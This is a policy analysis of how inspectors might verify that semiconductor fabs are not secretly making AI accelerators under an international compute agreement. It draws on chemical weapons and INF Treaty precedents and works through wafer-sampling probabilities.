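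Using more weak chips helps much less with a larger run. If an agreement forbade only runs a thousand times bigger, at 10²⁷ operations, such a run would take three million V100s and more than 900 megawatts. The Berkeley fab could make the 100,000 wafers in only two months, so the main obstacles would be the power, packaging, fast memory and network rather than the dies. Chips constantly exchange results during training, and the more chips share the work, the more time they spend waiting for each other. It is easier to spread many separate copies of a finished model over weak chips, provided each copy fits in the memory of a small group of them.

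Because a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, Scher and Thiergart want verification to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times longer. Holding a state to V100-class chips instead of B200s reduces performance per chip by only a factor of 18, and the state can make up for that by making more chips. They add that weaker measures can still be useful in combination, which is probably the fairest view of the ceiling.

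A low limit also gives inspectors more fabs to cover. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for monitoring at plants "producing or potentially producing" AI chips. If 28-nanometre lines count as potential producers, that includes many more fabs than the handful that make leading accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that fab controls weaken as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They are writing about secret fabs, which are easier to build when cruder chips are enough, but the argument applies equally to declared lines that nobody thought worth monitoring.

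### Ordinary changes and false alarms

Fabs move, add and modify tools for reasons unrelated to AI. There is plenty of evidence of this, though nobody seems to publish how often it happens. The 2003 roadmap assumed that a fab moving to a new node would keep about 80 percent of its equipment and replace the rest. TSMC's more recent figures for neighbouring nodes suggest a somewhat smaller change.

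Some fab retrofits can look alarming because they involve much the same changes an inspector would look for in a secret expansion. Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor manufacturers weigh ‘dense pack’ retrofitting* describes fabs moving tools closer together to gain space, which also changes the walkways around them. Larger machines can require higher ceilings and wider doors. In one project, builders installed a temporary lift outside the fab and altered its outer wall and loading dock to get a tool to the second level.

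Owners also relocate, resell or scrap tools. Compound Semiconductor, a trade magazine, calls this a potential "logistical nightmare" because specialists must decontaminate the equipment and protect its value. A tool missing from its bay may be in a truck, a warehouse or another company's fab. That uncertainty matters because, according to Patel and colleagues, Chinese firms can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, restricted or not.

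If the operator of a 1,000-tool line adds, removes, moves or modifies 10 percent of its tools a year, an inspector who visits every three months would find about 25 differences each time. If paperwork explained 95 percent of them, five a year would remain unexplained. Across 20 such lines, that makes 100 a year. Somebody would have to investigate each one, and a host government may resent the investigation. These rates are guesses that a field test could replace with measurements.

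How much an unexplained change should worry an inspector depends on a ratio:

chance of seeing the change if the line has switched / chance of seeing it if the line has not

On the five-nanometre phone line, a switch to accelerators needs no new tools. A moved etcher is about as likely with a switch as without one, so the ratio is close to one and finding the change should not alter the inspector's opinion. On the 28-nanometre line, the ratio is high for some changes. Suppose equipment for fin-shaped transistors would turn up in 95 percent of switches to leading accelerators and in only 5 percent of lines that hadn't switched. The ratio is then 19, and an inspector who initially put the chance of a switch at 1 percent should raise it to about 16 percent, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

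The baseline also becomes less accurate over time. If changes fall on tools at random at the assumed rate of 10 percent a year, only 73 percent of the entries would still be correct after three years. Prior notice of equipment changes, like the notice Iran owed the IAEA, would keep the record current, and fabs already track their machines closely. But inspectors would have to check the updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as something governments could deploy now, but one that takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

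Whole fabs change use too. Companies closed or repurposed 97 of them in a decade, according to I-Connect007's *97 IC Wafer Fabs Closed or Repurposed During Past Decade*. Samsung, for instance, was converting a memory fab to make image sensors. The draft by Scher and colleagues would end monitoring of a plant once inspectors had satisfactorily overseen its closure or conversion. A layout check works well for closure, because an empty clean room can't make chips, but poorly for conversion from accelerators to phone processors, because the tools would still be there after inspections ended.

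### Missed, late or unclear

A weakened safeguard might make inspectors less likely to notice a violation, slower to notice it, or less sure what they had found. The five functions weaken in different ways.

Inspectors can still use a layout baseline in a fab to place monitors and to search for undeclared rooms, tools and exits. Routine changes to the fab mainly make it harder to explain some of what the search finds. An unlisted machine, for example, may be an early sign of cheating or a delivery that somebody forgot to report.

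A layout baseline would still let inspectors estimate a fab's capacity, but less precisely than a centrifuge cascade's. If the estimate could be off by a factor of two, inspectors could tell that a line was far too large for its declared output. They would probably miss a line making 10 percent more than declared, unless they knew its products well enough to narrow the range.

For the ceiling, the chance of detection also falls to almost zero for chips that the line's tools can make, but it stays high for chips they can't. A 28-nanometre line is therefore reassuring under an agreement that limits only the densest chips, but not under one that forbids every chip useful for training.

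A layout baseline gives no warning when the permitted and prohibited chips are made at the same node. When they need different tools, it can give better warning than it did at Fordow, because the tools arrive months before the first chips are finished. ITRS allowed 13 weeks between moving in equipment for a new node and finishing the first lot, and recent chips take longer. Inspectors visiting every three months would usually see the new tools before any chips were finished, though they might not know which chips the tools were for.

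More frequent visits can provide earlier warning, as they did at Fordow, and they would help on the 28-nanometre line. Even daily checks of the tools against the record would not help on the five-nanometre line, because all the tools would be in place whichever chip was on the wafers.

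## Earlier treaties and plants that could make both permitted and prohibited goods

The same tools on a five-nanometre line can make permitted or prohibited chips, so inspectors have to check something other than the layout. Two earlier treaties dealt with plants that posed a similar problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers chemical plants that might switch from making pesticides or medicines to making nerve agents. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, banned one Soviet missile but let the factory that had assembled it keep assembling a similar one.

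### Chemical plants that change product between batches

A dedicated continuous plant resembles a centrifuge cascade. Raw materials constantly enter at one end and product leaves at the other. The pipes and vessels are sized for one reaction, so changing the product usually means rebuilding part of the plant.

A multipurpose batch plant can run many different reactions in a few stirred vessels. Operators load the ingredients, heat or cool them for some hours, and drain the result, often into a second vessel for the next step. After making one product for several weeks, they may wash out the equipment and switch to another, which takes different ingredients, temperatures and times, and perhaps a flexible hose between two vessels not previously connected. An inspector could see the hose, but operators move hoses so often that a new position would be weak evidence of a violation.

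A fab's recipes and routes work much like the batch plant's operating instructions. In both, the equipment only loosely limits what can be made. For example, nerve agents are extremely toxic and corrosive to make, so producing them in a plant without resistant vessels and good containment would be dangerous, but a ruthless government might accept risks that a company would not.

### How inspectors choose a site

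The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their closest precursors, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more peaceful uses.

Many multipurpose plants make none of the chemicals listed in the convention's schedules. The convention calls these plants "other chemical production facilities". Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare a site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. It must also declare a site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that occur in many nerve and blister agents.

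The declaration gives the owner, the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and the output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The annex doesn't require a drawing of the equipment, or even a statement that the plants are multipurpose. (India's form for Schedule 2 plants does ask whether a plant is dedicated or multipurpose, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, a guide from the country's national authority for the convention.)

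The OPCW then picks sites at random, giving extra weight to some according to geography, what it knows about each site and proposals from member states. No site can receive more than two of these inspections a year. A second limit applies to each state, counting these sites and its Schedule 3 sites together:

maximum inspections per year = 3 + 5 percent of declared sites, or 20 if that is lower

A state with 100 sites could receive eight inspections a year. The limit of 20 a year applies to states with 340 or more sites, so in a state with 1,000 sites, inspectors would visit the average site at most once every 50 years.

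NACWC counts 393 OPCW inspections of all kinds in India up to 30 November 2024, apparently including 226 at other chemical production facilities. India had 19 inspections at these facilities in 2019, close to the ceiling, but during the pandemic it had only five in 2020 and none in 2021.

The thresholds also leave gaps. If a site makes 150 tonnes a year of a phosphorus compound and little else, the state must declare it, but the OPCW can't inspect it under these rules. Below 30 tonnes, the state need not declare it. A small, versatile plant may suit a secret weapons programme better than a huge one that makes a single bulk chemical, yet only the huge one is always on the list. A state that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection, which these limits do not restrict.

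### What inspectors may see, ask for and sample

The OPCW must give at least 120 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. The inspectors have 24 hours at the site unless the state agrees to more. They check that the site's activities match the declaration and, above all, that there is no sign of a Schedule 1 chemical.

Inspectors concentrate on the plants that put the site on the list. The host can manage their access, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers, and must agree before they can see records or other parts of the site. However, OPCW guidelines recommend that the host have records ready when the inspection begins. Under the same guidelines, the host should explain in its opening briefing whether each plant runs in batches or continuously, and whether it is dedicated or multipurpose.

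*Inspection Preparation Advice for OCPF Declarers*, from Sweden's export control authority, ISP, also suggests that companies have production figures to hand, possibly by month, week or batch, along with details of how the plant disposes of its effluent. Inspectors can use such records to check whether the ingredients and waste fit the declared product. A company that gave a false product name would then have to falsify several other entries to match.

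Inspectors may also take samples and analyse them on site for undeclared scheduled chemicals. If a result remains unclear, an outside laboratory can analyse a sample, but only with the state's agreement. Sampling can detect production that has already stopped, because residues may survive in a seal, a filter or a waste tank. The analysis need not reveal much else, since operators can set an instrument to report only matches with a list of prohibited substances.

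Layout is a minor part of chemical weapons inspection reports. The OPCW (2015) template includes a site diagram only "when judged valuable". Each report carries a confidentiality marking, which can be as high as "highly protected".

Some weaknesses of these inspections would matter less in a fab. So few fabs make cutting-edge AI chips that inspectors could visit all of them regularly instead of choosing sites by lottery. Five days' notice would also help a cheating operator less. In a batch plant, five days is enough to finish a batch, wash the vessel and start making something harmless. A large fab that had switched a tenth of its output to accelerators would have hundreds of unfinished lots to hide. The operator would have to scrap them, smuggle them out or risk inspectors opening the boxes.

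The chemical test wouldn't work in a chip fab. A vessel that has held a nerve agent may hold traces of it, but a scanner keeps no trace of the pattern it printed an hour ago. Phone processors and accelerators on the same node are also made with largely the same gases, metals and acids, so a swab from an etching tool wouldn't distinguish them. The evidence is in the patterns on the wafer and reticle and in the fab's data, which are what a chipmaker most wants to hide.

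### The gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The treaty did not cover the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Article VI (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987) allowed each side to produce such a missile if only one of its stages was "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned missile and the two stages were not interchangeable.

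The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and continued to assemble SS-25s there. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-25's second stage was about 7 percent longer than the SS-20's, at 3.07 metres compared with 2.87.

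The treaty excluded missile production plants from its ordinary inspections. Instead, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at the gate of one of the other side's plants for up to 13 years, but the inspectors could not go inside.

The inspectors did check the layout of the boundary. According to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the plant had one railway line and one road out, and the Americans patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter from the first day. On patrol, they could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it. Aircraft could land inside only in an emergency.

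At the gate, the Soviet side had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage. Under the inspection protocol on the FAS site, the Americans had the right to weigh and measure vehicles as they left. In December 1989, the two governments agreed to stop weighing vehicles and to open the longer ones instead (*Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, FAS). Railcars under 14 metres, and trucks with cargo sections under 14 metres, could pass unopened.

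Inspectors entered each railcar declared to hold a large missile and measured the canister. They could then image the contents with CargoScan, an X-ray system big enough for a railcar. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister to have opened and view the missile inside. These random checks were meant to deter the Soviet side from putting an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

The Soviet Union had a matching right at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the American Pershing II. The plant was a working commercial site, and according to FAS, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. At first the Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod. They could ignore any cargo shorter or narrower than the Pershing stage.

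### An X-ray that showed only part of the missile

The memorandum sets out in detail how the Americans could use CargoScan without learning too much about the SS-25.

The Soviet side marked the outside of the railcar to show where the image should begin and end. The Americans pulled the car past the machine on a cable, turning the beam on at the first mark and off at the second. They could image the length of the second stage and a little beyond it. The image covered only strips along the top and bottom of that length, leaving out a band 139 centimetres wide in the middle. The strips showed where the straight casing ended and began to curve, which was enough to measure the stage.

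The Soviet side could shield the rest of the missile. It also placed radiation detectors on the railcar, inside and outside the permitted area, and both sides read them afterwards. If the beam had gone outside that area, the Americans had to erase the image and start again. If the machine broke down and they couldn't fix it within four hours, the railcar could normally leave without a scan.

The two governments were similarly careful about Magna. They agreed not to use an X-ray system there for the time being, and specified that any later system should have a resolution no better than 10 millimetres.

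The arrangement depended on finding a feature that distinguished the two missiles and revealed little else, and the length of a stage did both. For chips, the best equivalent might be die size, which an inspector could measure without studying the circuit. But a large die isn't necessarily an accelerator, and a designer can split an accelerator into several smaller dies.

### The dispute of March 1990

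CargoScan was late and was still not working in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect. According to FAS, Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, the Americans had to deliver and test the machine, and Soviet officials then had to approve the equipment and operating procedures. The United States did not consider its monitoring fully operational until CargoScan worked.

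By late February 1990 the Americans considered the scanner ready, but the Soviet side did not. When a railcar carrying a missile came out on 1 March, the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused, and both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a nearby building while their governments talked. On 9 March Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving. The Americans had the canister opened and looked inside, and the railcar left without a scan. Two more railcars left that day after manual inspection, also without scans and over American objections, according to FAS.

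Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both sides then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. By the end of the month, inspectors were scanning the railcars.

Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, later described the episode in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015). He recalled that the Soviet side worried the X-rays might affect the solid fuel or reveal design details. When the inspectors shone their torches into the open canister, they saw three stages, which suggested the missile was an SS-25. The American government called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

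Opening the canister as a fallback gave the Americans reasonable assurance about the first missile, but the outcome depended on both governments wanting the treaty to work. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), similarly finds that success in compliance disputes under three treaties, including this one, often depended more on politics than on technology.

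Delay would cost far more at a fab. According to Lifflander, the Soviet side put the factory's fines for late delivery at $27,000. Holding the Berkeley fab's output for the same nine days would delay delivery of about 15,000 wafers, worth $300 million at $20,000 each.

### How close these cases come to a fab

The table compares the two precedents with an advanced fab, using the theoretical Berkeley fab for its output.

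| | Batch chemical plant | Votkinsk | Advanced fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Chemicals on a list | Specific types of missile | Chips above a limit, or built for AI |
| What inspectors checked | Activities, records, samples | Vehicles and missiles leaving the gate | No regime yet |
| Access inside | Limited, usually for 24 hours | None | Undecided |
| Evidence left in the equipment | Possible residues | Not checked | Probably none on a shared node |
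| Output to check | Tonnes of liquid or powder | Three missiles in the first nine days of March 1990 | About 600 boxes of wafers in nine days |

In one respect, both cases resemble a fab more than an enrichment plant does. At Fordow, inspectors could see from the connections between cascades that something had changed. An inspector might have learned very little from looking at a batch plant's hoses or the assembly hall in Votkinsk, so the negotiators had to find evidence in the product or the records. Anyone designing inspections for a line that makes phone chips on a process node shared with prohibited chips has the same problem.

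A fab is more like Votkinsk in that it can make either of two similar products, and more like the batch plant in how its product changes. But the methods that worked at those plants relied on conditions that a fab lacks.

The most obvious difference is size. The American inspectors could let any vehicle shorter than 14 metres pass without inspection, because it couldn't hold an SS-20. No size threshold would work at a fab, because a worker's car could carry thousands of accelerator dies.

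The number of shipments also matters. Inspectors could measure every large missile that left Votkinsk, and the eight openings a year were an extra deterrent. Suppose they opened eight boxes a year at the Berkeley fab, and one box in a hundred held accelerators. There would be a 92 percent chance that they opened none of the boxes with accelerators, while about 180,000 working accelerators (750 to a box) left the building. Opening far more boxes would improve the odds of detection, but it would also reveal far more of the fab's business.

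Inspectors at a chip fab would also see more sensitive information than missile inspectors did. The Soviet Union could reveal the length of a missile stage and still hide nearly everything else about the missile. The circuit that makes a chip an accelerator is also the customer's design, and a foundry may print designs for dozens of competing customers. Chemical companies also worry about exposing their processes, but an instrument can search for listed molecules and ignore the rest. Nobody can write a comparable list of forbidden circuits, because engineers keep designing new ones.

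New products complicated inspections even at Votkinsk, where, according to the State Department's account, later talks dealt with how to inspect new missiles leaving the plant. Missile designs change slowly enough for diplomats to negotiate over each one. But a busy foundry may start making several new chips in a month, so its inspectors would need a rule that covered designs nobody had seen when the agreement was signed.

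Inspections would also be harder to make reciprocal. Each superpower let the other's inspectors work outside one of its missile plants. The leading fabs, by contrast, are concentrated in a few places, above all Taiwan, and a government that let inspectors in would expose its companies' secrets to countries that may have no comparable plant to open in return.

Staffing looks manageable, since thirty inspectors at each of twenty fabs would come to 600 people. A fab in an industrial park would also be easier to supply than the American compound at Votkinsk, which needed ten cargo flights of furniture and equipment in January 1989 alone. But inspectors at a gate see only what passes through it. The right to monitor Votkinsk ran out in 2001, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 after the United States withdrew over alleged Russian violations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian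 Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records. That dispute concerned a cruise missile, and inspectors at one gate would not have seen a missile that Russia built elsewhere.

The enrichment plant is still the better precedent for access. IAEA inspectors could enter Fordow at two hours' notice, return within days and follow uranium from one cylinder to the next. Inspectors would not be able to follow wafers through a fab that closely with either a single day of managed access or a permanent post outside the fence.

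## Verifying reticles, recipes and wafers as well as layout

Inspectors can't use a layout baseline to detect that a five-nanometre line has switched from phone chips to accelerators, because the switch changes nothing that the baseline records. An agreement could add a configuration baseline, which is a verified record of the reticles, recipes and routes that a declared line may use. Inspectors would check the line against both this record and the floor plan, and would open some of the wafer boxes to see whether the wafers match the record.

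No government is known to have tried this, and the published proposals contain only pieces of it.

### What the proposals contain

Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include fab inspections: those by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues.

Scher and Thiergart cover the idea briefly in a long catalogue of methods. Human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits would check that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorized. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, but they don't explain how an inspector would recognize an unauthorized chip. The next entry comes closer to explaining this. A small group of experts from each country would evaluate chip designs, then test a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that the fab had followed the designs.

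Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to determine how many chips a fab makes and what kind. Inspectors would infer the possible kinds of chip from the lithography machines, and the maximum quantity from the number of machines or the floor area. They could also examine a sample of chips, perhaps partway through production. In both papers, though, the sampling is meant to confirm that AI chips contain whatever control features an agreement requires. Finding AI chips on a line that should have none is a different task, although inspectors could do both in the same visit.

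The fullest sketch of a verification regime for fabs is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, who offers it as a demonstration, not a policy proposal. He suggests guarding against a fab that under-reports its output with instruments on the chip-making machines, checks on what the fab buys, and continuous monitoring at the gate, like that at Votkinsk. He adds inspections and design information verification to guard against hidden machines.

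These measures work best where a fab makes only AI chips, because counting wafers then measures AI chip output. On a mixed line, the wafer count would stay the same if the fab switched products, and the fab would keep buying much the same gases and silicon. Someone would have to examine the wafers, at the gate or earlier, to learn what was on them.

Baker's later work moves away from fabs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, all concerned with how data centres use their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say it covers tracking chip production but not inspecting fabs.

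According to the commentary on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, AI chips and phone chips made with the same process are "easily differentiated" because AI chips currently have large high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices.

This is right for finished chips at the two extremes. Apple says the AI circuits in its 2023 phone processor, the A17 Pro, perform 35 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, the circuits' TPP is 280, less than a fiftieth of the H100's.

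A chip is harder to identify on the wafer than when it is finished. High-bandwidth memory joins the die during packaging, so an inspector in the fab would have to look for the circuits that connect to it, usually along the die's edges. Matrix-multiplying circuits distinguish AI chips only by degree, since phone processors have them too. The draft lists NPUs (neural processing units, as those circuits are usually called in phones) among its examples of AI chips. Elsewhere in the commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a chip's function from its outward characteristics. An inspector would therefore need to see some of the pattern on the reticle or the wafer.

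### Reticles

A reticle inventory would list every plate on the site, with its product, its layer and an identifying mark that inspectors had attached. An unlisted plate would be a fab's closest equivalent to an undeclared pipe in a centrifuge cascade.

The list would be long, since a fab with 50 products and 75 reticles for each would hold 3,750 plates, and scanners swap them all day. But inspectors could ignore movements inside the site and record only the plates that enter or leave it. If each product lasted two years, about two new sets, or 150 plates, would arrive in a typical month, plus replacements for worn ones. The IAEA checks around 25,000 seals a year, according to Baker's 2023 paper, so the volume of work is not the main difficulty.

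Seals would suit reticles that no permitted product needs, such as accelerator reticle sets left over from before an agreement. An inspector could seal their storage pods and check the seals on each visit. Seals would offer little protection if the operator could secretly order duplicates, so the inventory would also have to cover the mask shops. Leading chipmakers often run their own mask shops.

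An inventory proves only that the labels match the list. To learn whether a plate marked "phone processor, layer 12" belongs to a phone processor, someone has to compare its pattern with an approved design. Mask shops already scan finished plates and compare them with the data used to write them. Going from that data back to the engineers' drawing is harder, because the shapes on the plate include corrections for the way light bends, and calculating those corrections requires the chipmaker's confidential process model. Finally, someone has to work out what the drawn circuit does. Baker and colleagues list a version of this step, checking whether a scanned hardware layout matches the code that specifies the circuit, as an open research problem.

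Finding a small back door that a hostile manufacturer has hidden among billions of transistors requires a demanding standard of inspection. Finding an accelerator is easier, because its matrix-multiplying circuits take up a good part of the die and repeat in a regular grid. A blurred picture of one or two layers might be enough to raise suspicion. The reticle carries the pattern at four times its printed size, so a visitor could see with the naked eye whether it holds one very large die or eight small ones.

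Inspecting reticles could expose major trade secrets, because a full set contains the customer's entire physical design. The customer may be a foreign company with no say in the inspection. Negotiators could limit inspectors to certain layers and a coarse resolution, as they did with the X-ray strips at Votkinsk. They could also have a machine vetted by both sides do the comparison and display only "match" or "no match". Someone would have to develop this machine and convince both governments that it wouldn't leak designs or miss violations.

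Reticles are physical objects, so an inspector can count them or pick one up without using the operator's software. But to find out which reticles the scanners used last week, the inspector relies on that software, because the record is in the scanners' logs.

### Recipes and routes

The fab's manufacturing execution system (MES) holds a more complete record of production than any set of reticles, and an inspector who could trust that record would need little else.

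But the operator owns the records, and a state that wanted to cheat could keep a false set. Cryptographic hashes would partly help. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file, and changing even one setting in the file changes the string. If the fab gave inspectors a hash of every route and recipe, they could later check that a file was unchanged without having read it. The process settings would stay private unless the inspectors asked for the original file during a dispute.

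A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that the file describes a phone processor or that the tool ran that file.

Hashing every recipe in full would also produce many mismatches, because engineers adjust recipes all the time. If a fab has 20,000 recipes and changes 1 percent of them in a week, inspectors would face 200 mismatches, nearly all from small adjustments such as a slightly longer etch or a lower pressure. They could avoid most of these by hashing only the parts of a route that identify the product, such as the order of the lithography steps and the reticle for each. Those parts change when a customer revises a chip, which happens much less often.

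Regular deposits would make the records more useful. The IAEA uses mailbox declarations, in which an operator reports its activities before it knows whether inspectors are coming, in a system that doesn't let it change the entries later. A fab could deposit a hash of its production log every day. It could still falsify the log, but it would have to do so that day and keep the false version consistent with everything inspectors might find on the floor for months afterwards.

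Inspectors could test the log against other evidence. They could install their own instruments on the scanners to count passes, and the total should equal the number of wafers multiplied by the layers each one needs. They could also compare wafers started with chips shipped, a check similar to the IAEA's material accounting, but an operator could hide diverted wafers by understating the yield. If a line starts 20,000 wafers a month, uses 1,000 of them for accelerators and gets an 80 percent yield on the phone processors, it will ship 5 percent fewer phone processors than expected. The operator can explain the whole shortfall by reporting a yield of 76 percent. A shortfall of uranium-235 is much harder to explain, because enrichment does not destroy it.

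People are also a check on the records, because a switch would involve mask makers, process engineers, planners and packaging staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues are more guarded about such programmes, whose success they think depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

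### Wafers in process

Opening a box of wafers gives the most direct answer, because the inspector sees what the scanners printed, regardless of what the MES has recorded. The first patterned layer shows the outline of the dies. The transistors come next, before any of the wiring, so an inspector can learn from a wafer lot fairly early in its route.

This check relies very little on the operator's software if inspectors choose positions on the factory floor (a shelf, a tool's loading port, a vehicle on the rail) and ask for whatever boxes are there. If they picked lots from a list in the MES instead, the operator could leave some off.

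Checking whether dies match a product registered for the line also copes well with legitimate changes. An engineer can retune many recipes or move an etcher without altering the pattern on the dies. The exceptions are test wafers and prototypes, which match no registered product because they are new. An agreement would have to allow a limited number of these, since an unlimited allowance would be an obvious way to hide production.

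Secrecy remains a problem, but inspectors can do without much of the detail. Die size and a coarse image may be enough for most lots, and inspectors could look more closely only at lots where those seem wrong. The fab's own optical inspection machines could take the images, which would avoid contaminating the wafers. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody had tampered with the machines.

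Inspections also have a cost in lost production. Baker's 2023 estimate of inspection costs assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and he warns that the cost could otherwise be much higher. Pulling a few dozen lots aside for half an hour each would delay those lots slightly, while stopping the line to count everything in it would be far more expensive.

### How many lots inspectors would have to open

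Suppose a share f of the lots in a fab are prohibited, and inspectors pick n lots at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of being innocent, so the chance that all of them are innocent is (1 − f)ⁿ, and

chance of finding at least one prohibited lot = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 95 percent and solving for n gives:

| Prohibited share of lots | Lots to examine for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
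| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Baker's paper uses an equivalent formula for sampling chips in data centres. The formula doesn't include the size of the fab because it treats each pick as independent, as if inspectors returned every lot to the pool before choosing again. This slightly overstates the work in a real fab. With 24 prohibited lots among 2,400, inspectors who never examined the same lot twice would need to check about 280 lots instead of 299.

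The other assumptions are less safe. Inspectors must choose lots at random, and the operator must be unable to predict or influence the choice. Every lot must be available, including those in storage and inside tools. Inspectors must also recognize every prohibited lot they examine. If they recognized only half of the prohibited lots, a true share of 5 percent would mean a recognizable share of 2.5 percent, and they would have to examine 119 lots instead of 59.

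Operators who wanted to defeat the sampling would try to break these assumptions. They might keep some boxes out of the pool or design a chip to look like something else. Mixing prohibited wafers into boxes of permitted ones wouldn't help them much if inspectors drew one wafer at random from each box they chose, because the chance of drawing a prohibited wafer would be the same however the operators distributed the wafers.

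A line that starts 20,000 wafers a month, in 800 lots of 25, has 2,400 lots in process if its cycle time is three months. If the operator uses 5 percent of the line for accelerators, it starts 40 accelerator lots a month, containing 1,000 wafers.

The number of chips depends on die size and yield. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, and the standard geometric formula, which allows for the wasted edge of a round wafer, fits about 63 of them on a 300-millimetre wafer. Call it 60. Fabs rarely publish their yields, so the second figure is an assumption:

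| Share of dies that work | Accelerators per month from 5% of the line |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 80% | 48,000 |

Thirty thousand H100-class chips running at 30 percent of their peak speed would perform 10²⁴ operations, the largest training run the draft treaty would allow, in about 31 hours. A single lot, with 750 working chips, would take 52 days. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one lot among 2,400, inspectors would have to examine 2,280 of them. Sampling therefore can't enforce such a strict limit at the fab. Scher and colleagues don't rely on sampling for this, since their draft also prohibits anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. But 16 chips would be about half the working dies on one wafer.

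Sampling is much more likely to detect a violation that requires more chips. A run of 10²⁷ operations, completed in 100 days, would need about 390,000 H100-class chips, which this line would take 13 months to make with 5 percent of its wafers. Inspectors who examined 59 lots every month would almost certainly find some of these chips. If the operator used only 1 percent of the wafers, each visit would still have a 45 percent chance of finding some, and the operator would have less than a one in a thousand chance of going undetected for a year.

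### More time to catch a switch than at Fordow

A fab's long cycle time helps inspectors who examine wafers, because a prohibited lot stays in the building for months. The cascades at Fordow, by contrast, were producing enriched uranium within days of the change.

| | Reconnected cascade | Phone line switched to a proven accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make the change | Hours | Hours to a few weeks |
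| Time until usable product | Days at most | About 4 to 6 months |
| What an inspector could find meanwhile | Changed pipes or valves | Unfinished accelerator wafers |
| How the operator could remove the evidence | Restore the connections | Finish, scrap or smuggle out the lots |
| Gap between visits that still gives early warning | Days | About a month |

Suppose the operator of the 20,000-wafer line starts using 5 percent of it for accelerators the day after a visit, and inspectors examine 59 lots at the end of each month. At first, prohibited lots are a small share of the lots in the building, because most of those lots were started before the switch.

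| Visit | Prohibited share of lots in the fab | Chance that this visit finds one | Chance of having found one by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 1 | 1.7% | 63% | 63% |
| End of month 2 | 3.3% | 86% | 95% |
| End of month 3 | 5% | 95% | 99.8% |

On these assumptions, inspectors would probably discover the switch before the first accelerator wafer was finished, and well before anyone could package it. The unfinished wafers would still be in the fab, and an agreement could require the operator to stop work on them.

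Monthly visits are more likely to miss rushed lots. At the fastest rate Leachman reports, a chip with 89 layers would still take 71 days, so inspectors visiting monthly would have two chances to catch it. But if Rapidus meets its 15-day target, a rushed lot could enter and leave between two monthly visits. Since a fab can rush only a few lots, this matters most where an agreement sets a very low limit.

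### Who decides that a design is prohibited

All these checks need a rule for sorting designs. Phone processors and H100s are easy to sort, but some other chips are harder to classify. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has no high-bandwidth memory, but its TPP of about 5,285 exceeds the American export threshold of 4,800. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100.

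The United States has already had to write a rule of this kind for foundries. In January 2025, after the Sophgo case, the Commerce Department told them to presume that any logic chip made at about 16 nanometres or below was a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if the department had approved or authorized the chip's designer. Otherwise the foundry, or an approved packaging company, could attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The limit was due to rise in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.)

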